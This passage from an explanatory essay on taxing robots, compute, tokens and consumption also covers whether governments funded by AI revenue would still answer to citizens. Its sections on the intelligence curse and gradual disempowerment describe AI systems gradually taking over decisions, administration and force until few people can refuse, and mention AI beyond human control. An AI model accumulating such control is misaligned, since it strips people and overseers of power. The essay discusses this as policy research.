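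Researchers who have calculated the best robot tax find that it should be temporary or small. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model workers who chose a routine occupation before automation became cheap and can no longer switch. The best policy taxes robots only until those workers retire, because younger people can choose other occupations. That implies a tax lasting a few decades. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning use estimates of how robots have changed wages at different income levels to calculate a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, with no set end date. They also find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising.

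Others would start taxing later. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reports Uwe Thuemmel's finding that governments should subsidise robots while automation is new and tax them once they become cheap and inequality widens. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work instead. The timing differs between the models because they make different assumptions about who can change jobs and how easily.

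Gates's tax would be far heavier than any of this. At the 25.5 percent rate on labour, the tax on a $100,000 robot that does $50,000 of work a year would be $12,750, or almost 13 percent of the robot's price every year. A tax of the size this research supports, such as Costinot and Werning's 3.7 percent, might protect some workers but would raise too little to replace the taxes they pay. The United States had about 20 industrial robots per thousand manufacturing workers in 2019, or roughly 250,000. If each were worth $100,000, a 3.7 percent tax would raise less than $1 billion, compared with last year's $200 billion shortfall in Social Security's retirement fund.

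Legal scholars have mostly argued about whether taxes treat workers and machines fairly. Abbott and Bogenschneider, in *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018), contend that firms automate partly to save tax, because they owe no payroll tax on machines and can claim generous deductions for them. Their proposals include denying some deductions to firms that automate, charging those firms a levy like the one that funds unemployment insurance, and giving tax breaks for employing people. All of these require a legal test of what counts as automation. Xavier Oberson, a Swiss tax lawyer who has considered whether robots could become taxpayers, thinks the definition of a robot should not depend on its physical form. Otherwise a firm would owe tax on a mechanical arm but not on a program that replaced its whole accounts department. But a definition that covers software also covers spreadsheets, which raises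 Summers's objection again. Lawrence Katz, another commentator on Acemoglu and colleagues, expected firms to relabel their equipment to avoid an automation tax.

Governments have done very little to tax automation. In February 2017 the European Parliament rejected a tax on robot owners that would have funded support or retraining for displaced workers (Washington Examiner, *Is it time for a robot tax?*). That year South Korea moved to cut its tax credit for investment in automation, then worth 3 to 7 percent of the spending, by up to 2 percentage points. The change only made a subsidy less generous, but commentators called it the world's first robot tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. It also reports that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax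 tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which a data centre pays whether or not its software replaces workers. The biggest recent change, the US return to full expensing in 2025, made automation cheaper.

### Consumption first, AI capital later

Korinek and Lockwood would at first tax household spending rather than machines. A consumption tax reaches income from any source, including wages and dividends, once somebody spends it. They show that a 25 percent tax on spending is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 percent tax on existing wealth. In either case, a person with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods. As wages shrink, the wealth part provides a larger share of the revenue.

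A consumption tax also preserves the reward for saving. Someone who invests $100 and spends the proceeds in ten years pays the same rate as someone who spends the $100 today. A tax on the normal return to capital falls only on the person who invests, so it discourages the investment that economic growth depends on.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax replacing every other American tax would need a rate of about 37.5 percent, since taxes come to about a quarter of GDP and consumption to about two thirds. That is higher than the standard VAT rate in most European countries, which is 20-odd percent. Poorer households also spend a larger share of their income, which is why the government in the model returns revenue as an equal payment to everyone. Retired people would lose from a sudden switch because they already paid tax on their wages and would pay again when they spent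 their savings. If people evade the tax or do more for themselves at home, Korinek and Lockwood would accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second-best way to redistribute income.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, considers a shift from taxing wages to taxing spending a smaller change than it seems. VATs are already common, and the United States exempts many forms of saving from income tax, so for most households its income tax works rather like a tax on spending. In his view, the harder problem is what to do for people who no longer have work.

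A consumption tax fails if household spending is only a tiny part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood imagine this happening at a later stage, when autonomous AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, hold nearly all the capital and reinvest what it earns. The government would then have to tax the AI capital itself, and decide each year how much to take for people and how much to leave to grow.

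In their simplest model, the best annual tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. It does not depend on how fast the capital grows. Faster growth increases the reward for saving, but it also makes people richer later, so they need extra savings less. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. Under another common assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent if capital grows 20 percent a year before tax.

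Suppose capital starts at 100 and grows by 20 percent a year before tax. In the first year, a 4 percent tax on the year-end value of 120 collects 4.8, and an 11 percent tax collects 13.2. But after tax, the capital grows by about 15 percent a year at the lower rate and about 7 percent at the higher rate, so from the fifteenth year on, the lower rate collects more each year.

Korinek and Lockwood assign compute taxes, which are taxes on the chips, data centres or processing used to train and run AI, to this later stage. While people still do most of the consuming, a data centre is a production good, and taxing it reduces output that governments could tax through consumption instead. Once AI systems own the capital and consume little that a government can tax, the hardware may be one of the few things left to tax.

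Weinzierl asks why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. If people do remain in control, he sees less reason to wait before taxing capital, because most countries already tax profits, dividends and capital gains despite the theory against it. He thinks they do so partly to make the economic system seem legitimate. The 4 percent rate is therefore best read as the pace at which to draw on a growing stock of capital that a government can still tax, and it is no guide to tax rates in the 2020s.

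### What a 10 percent VAT would buy

Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, proposed a consumption tax as a response to automation. His plan would have paid every adult citizen $1,000 a month, funded in part by a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT). With about 235 million adult citizens, the payments would have cost roughly $2.8 trillion a year. Yang's campaign expected the VAT to raise $800 billion, less than 30 percent of the cost.

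Americans spent about $14 trillion on consumption at the time, so even a 10 percent VAT with no exemptions would have raised only $1.4 trillion, half the cost of Yang's plan. He counted on several other sources for the rest. People who already received some welfare benefits would have had to choose between those and the new payment, and the campaign expected economic growth to bring in hundreds of billions of dollars in extra tax.

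The gross cost exaggerates the burden, because many households would have returned part of the money through the VAT. If shops passed the whole tax on to customers, a single adult spending $120,000 a year on taxed goods would have paid $12,000 in VAT, as much as they received. Few people spend that much, so most would have gained, and the government would still have had to fund the difference.

The same VAT looks much more adequate for protecting existing programmes. US consumption is now about $22 trillion, and if a 10 percent VAT reached the same fraction of it as Yang's campaign assumed, it would raise about $1.2 trillion a year. Social Security's retirement fund gets about $1.13 trillion a year from payroll taxes. The VAT could replace all of that if Congress assigned the money to the fund, but it could not also pay everyone a basic income.

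Yang has since moved towards taxing the technology itself. Michel lists him among the supporters of a tax on computing power in 2026, but Korinek and Lockwood place such a tax much later in their scheme.

### Taxing compute and tokens

Some people support a compute tax because it could slow automation. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, calls it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation" (quoted by Michel). If firms are replacing workers faster than those workers can find other work, making computing more expensive would give them more time. A temporary robot tax has the same rationale, but a government could measure chips or electricity more easily than it could define a robot. However, a compute tax would also fall on uses of AI that don't replace workers. A hospital using AI to read scans alongside its radiologists would pay the same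 tax on the same amount of computing as a call centre using AI to replace its staff.

Michel's main objection is that the tax would accumulate along the production chain. A data centre would add it to the price of computing, a software company would pass it on in the price of its software, and a bank using the software would pass it on again. Consumers would pay a hidden tax that varied with how much computing went into each product. A VAT avoids this because businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy, so only the final customer bears it.

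He also thinks the base is too small and too mobile. An optimistic forecast that he cites puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion in 2027. Even a 100 percent tax on that, with no change in behaviour, would not cover the federal deficit, and companies would build their data centres abroad long before the rate got that high. Covering the whole deficit is a demanding test, though. A 10 percent tax would raise up to $140 billion if all the spending took place in the United States and none of it left. That is more than a tenth of the payroll tax that Social Security's retirement fund collects. The base is therefore big enough to matter, but it is unclear how much of it would stay. Johnson wants the tax to slow the building of data centres, and the more it did so, the less it would collect.

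A token tax would apply to AI's output, either per unit of text processed or on the revenue from selling it. Governments could charge it where the customer is, so companies could not avoid it by moving their data centres. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* opposes both token and compute taxes because firms would pay more the more they used AI to improve their work, and small firms would find the cost hardest to absorb. ITIF would instead broaden existing taxes, including those on consumption.

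Korinek and Lockwood suggest a version that avoids much of this criticism. They would tax tokens through the VAT system and exempt business use, so the tax would fall only on AI services that households buy. But businesses pay most of the wages that AI might replace, and their use of AI would be exempt. If 100 million people each spent $240 a year on an AI subscription, a 10 percent token tax would raise $2.4 billion a year. An ordinary VAT would tax those subscriptions anyway, along with everything else that households buy.

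## Whether states would still answer to citizens whose taxes they do not need

A government that collected enough from AI companies could fund itself without taxing wages. Several writers on AI think this would solve the budget problem but give the government less reason to listen to its citizens, because it would no longer need their money.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten whoever is in charge, by voting or rebelling. A government that depends on taxes from work gains when its citizens become more productive, so it pays for schools, roads and reliable courts. Similarly, software companies gave programmers free meals and did their laundry because programmers made them money and could leave.

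Drago and Laine next assume that AI will do almost all paid work better and more cheaply than people. Companies would then earn their profits from AI systems, and governments would get most of their revenue by taxing those companies. Money spent on a child's education would no longer come back as tax twenty years later, so the government would have no financial reason to fund schools, though parents might still want human teachers. Drago and Laine conclude that states and companies would lose their incentive to invest in people, and that people without wages would have little to bargain with.

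This is a claim about incentives, and Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist them for a long time. But they think incentives usually prevail eventually, and give examples from military history. When weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce, power belonged to the small elite of chariot-riding warriors who could have them. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth then spread more widely.

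They also suggest testing whether the curse has begun by checking whether governments' revenue starts to look like an oil state's. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. By that test, the curse has not begun in the United States, where most federal revenue still comes from taxes on work. Even in the worst of Windfall Trust's simulations, in which an average rich country collects 15 percent less over ten years, the government would still need all its taxpayers.

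### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. It distinguishes the explicit control people have over a state, through means such as elections, from the implicit control that comes from the state's need for their work and cooperation. It suggests that implicit control may matter more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

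Taxes are only part of that implicit control. Rulers cannot badly mistreat the families of their own soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials and judges use their discretion when a rule would be cruel in a particular case. If AI took over surveillance, weapons, administration and legal work, far fewer people could refuse.

Drago and Laine also expect AI to replace soldiers and officials, so the two accounts differ mainly in who ends up with power and whether anyone seeks it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the people who run governments and AI companies follow their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could happen without anyone intending it, and that AI systems might end up making most decisions. Ministries would hand work to AI because it did the work better, and governments would hand over more for fear of falling behind their rivals. Crime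 might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while governments still needed a large minority of their citizens as workers or soldiers, those citizens would keep much of their leverage, though the rest might not.

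### The comparison with oil states

No government has yet relied on taxes from AI, so both accounts draw on rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and need little from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, makes the comparison most bluntly, stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

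Oman does not fit that description well. Drago and Laine quote research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, each had a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

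Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Rulers want to stay in power and keep as much of the money as they can, so they build a welfare state when the threat is credible. Drago and Laine reply that this leaves the bad incentive in place, that a frightened ruler can always go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. Oman's rulers built clinics even though they never relied much on taxing work. If Drago and Laine are right about the drones, the Omani case suggests that a government's loss of fear would do more harm than its loss of wage taxes.

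Political scientists have argued for a quarter of a century about whether oil also hinders democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic than their incomes would suggest. It found at least limited support for three explanations: governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for stronger security forces, and their economies can grow without the social changes that tend to produce democracy. The first explanation is the closest to the worry about AI.

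Haber and Menaldo (2009) objected to comparing countries with one another. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in far more than oil, and researchers can mistake the effect of those older differences for the effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead compared each country with itself over a long period, and found that growing dependence on resources did not undermine democracy or make a transition to it less complete. The published version, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), attributes earlier results mostly to fixed differences between countries that researchers had failed to measure.

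In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) reexamined the same data, which start in 1800. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found a pronounced resource curse from about 1980. They argued that oil began to block transitions to democracy after governments in developing countries captured the profits, most of which had previously gone to foreign companies.

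But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American countries with oil were more democratic on average than their neighbours. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while producing a lot of oil.

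The best-supported claim is that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, found robust evidence for it. This is some reason to worry that AI revenue would also help dictatorships last, but it is weak evidence on whether such revenue would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's continued democracy to institutions that existed before the oil. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in which most countries became less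 democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On this evidence, established democracies have a good chance of surviving a change in their source of revenue.

The comparison with oil states could understate or overstate the danger. Even the richest oil state needs loyal soldiers and clerks, and Norway still taxes its people's wages heavily. AI might remove a government's need for both its citizens' work and their taxes, which no oil state has experienced. But if Andersen and Ross are right, the danger begins only when the government collects the profits. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI would become poorer but no less dependent on its taxpayers.

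### Votes, pensions and shareholders

One reply is that the right to vote does not depend on paying tax. Roughly two in five American households owe no federal income tax in a typical year, and they have the same right to vote as everyone else. A party that proposed to abandon people who had lost their jobs to AI would lose badly if those people were a majority.

Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse, but doubt that it is enough, because states would still compete with each other. A country that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could survive as a formality while the government depended less on public cooperation and became better at heading off protest.

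These replies are weaker over ten years than over fifty. A government elected in 2030 would face voters, judges and generals who all expected another election. To ignore the result of that election safely, it would need a police force and army that obeyed any order, and a change in the tax system could not provide that on its own.

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, since they hold a great deal of political power without working. According to a summary in The Political Quarterly of an article on ageing democracies, older voters have too much power, and governments serve their needs at the expense of future growth. Yet pensioners have advantages that permanently unemployed people would lack. They can say that they paid for their benefits, though Dynan and colleagues warn that replacing payroll taxes with general revenue on a large scale would undermine that claim. They also live among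 workers, whom governments still need and who expect to retire themselves. Pensioners' success therefore shows that votes can protect a large group that does not work, but not what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

If taxes came from shareholders instead of workers, a government might also go on bargaining with its taxpayers. Owners of capital can withhold investment or move their money abroad, which gives them more leverage than most employees have. But according to Federal Reserve data, the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold, so the government would be bargaining with a small part of the population.

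Drago and Laine propose spreading ownership widely while human work still has value. Eventually each person would have AI agents that acted for them and earned them an income. The state would tax that income, so it would again depend on its citizens for revenue. This would work only if millions of small owners could still compete with the largest AI companies, which is far from certain. If anyone could rent a similar agent for a few dollars, a person's own agent would not earn them much more than that.

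### Who could stop the payments

If people lived on a share of AI's profits, their security would depend on who could end the arrangement. *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax soon, before they lose the incentive, but a later legislature could still repeal the tax.

Some plans rely on companies instead of governments. *The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away a rising share of any extreme profits. Signing costs a company almost nothing at the time, because such profits are unlikely, and it could earn the company goodwill. The rate rises in brackets based on the company's profit as a share of world output. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that made $2.4 trillion in a year, or 2 percent of the total, would pay as follows under the paper's illustrative rates.

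| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,200 billion | $240 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company would owe about $251 billion, a tenth of its profit and about $30 for each person in the world. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion. The clause therefore insures against one company capturing a large part of the world economy, but would do nothing for a government gradually losing wage taxes.

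No AI company has publicly signed one. A company that had signed could try to move its profits into a business that had not, and someone would have to sue an extremely rich company to stop it. Softer commitments can change, as OpenAI's did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the company.

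In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed a national fund that would distribute company shares and cash to every adult. Large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. He estimated that 250 million adults would each receive about $13,500 a year within a decade, assuming that company and land values roughly doubled. That comes to $3.4 trillion a year. Congress could repeal the tax and end the payments, but taking back shares that people already owned would be much harder. Altman worried less about repeal than about voters continually awarding themselves more, and he suggested a constitutional amendment to fix the range of the tax.

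Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a token tax to Axios in May 2025, under which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. If the industry earned $100 billion from its models, this would raise $3 billion, or about $11 per American adult. An ordinary majority in Congress could abolish the tax. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepted much of the argument about lost leverage, writing that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population. The essay supports progressive taxation, either in general or aimed at AI companies, and reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, though nobody outside the company has a say in where that money goes.

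AI companies' policy papers have moved towards public ownership. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* (2025) lists token taxes, sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI and a low-rate tax on business wealth among ideas worth studying. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes relying more on taxes on capital and creating a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Filling the fund would cost AI companies money, and the paper leaves them and governments to work out how to do it.

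A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Dynan and colleagues think that public shareholdings would be harder to reverse than tax rates. A president and a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax, but selling or giving away the public's shares would face greater political and legal obstacles. Companies would also find it harder to avoid paying the public. They try to reduce their taxable profits so that they can pay shareholders more, and the public would be a shareholder. Korinek and Lockwood add that shares would pay most if wage taxes failed, because their value would rise as income moved from labour to capital.

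A public fund's assets may be safer than the payments citizens receive from it. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a permanent fund since the 1970s, and the state constitution protects the principal. For decades a formula set the yearly dividend to residents, but in 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that payment depended on the legislature's annual budget.

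The economist Philip Trammell and the writer Dwarkesh Patel (2025), whom Dynan and colleagues quote, argue that once most people have lost economic power they will lose political power too, and that only redistributing capital itself can keep power widely spread. If they are right, a generous basic income would not protect people for long, because the owners of capital could eventually get the payments cancelled.

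Dynan and colleagues describe two ways to give citizens such a stake. In one, everyone would hold a claim on a national fund. They could not sell the claim or borrow against it, and it would become a pension in old age. The government would choose the investments, and a later government could rewrite the terms, as it can with Social Security. In the other, each young adult would receive shares in a broad index fund to keep or sell. A government would have to confiscate private property to take those shares back. But an index of listed companies would leave out privately held firms, which Trammell and Patel estimate account for 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

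If citizens can sell their shares, they can end up with none. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people were short of money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would have prevented that but left the state in control of the shares.
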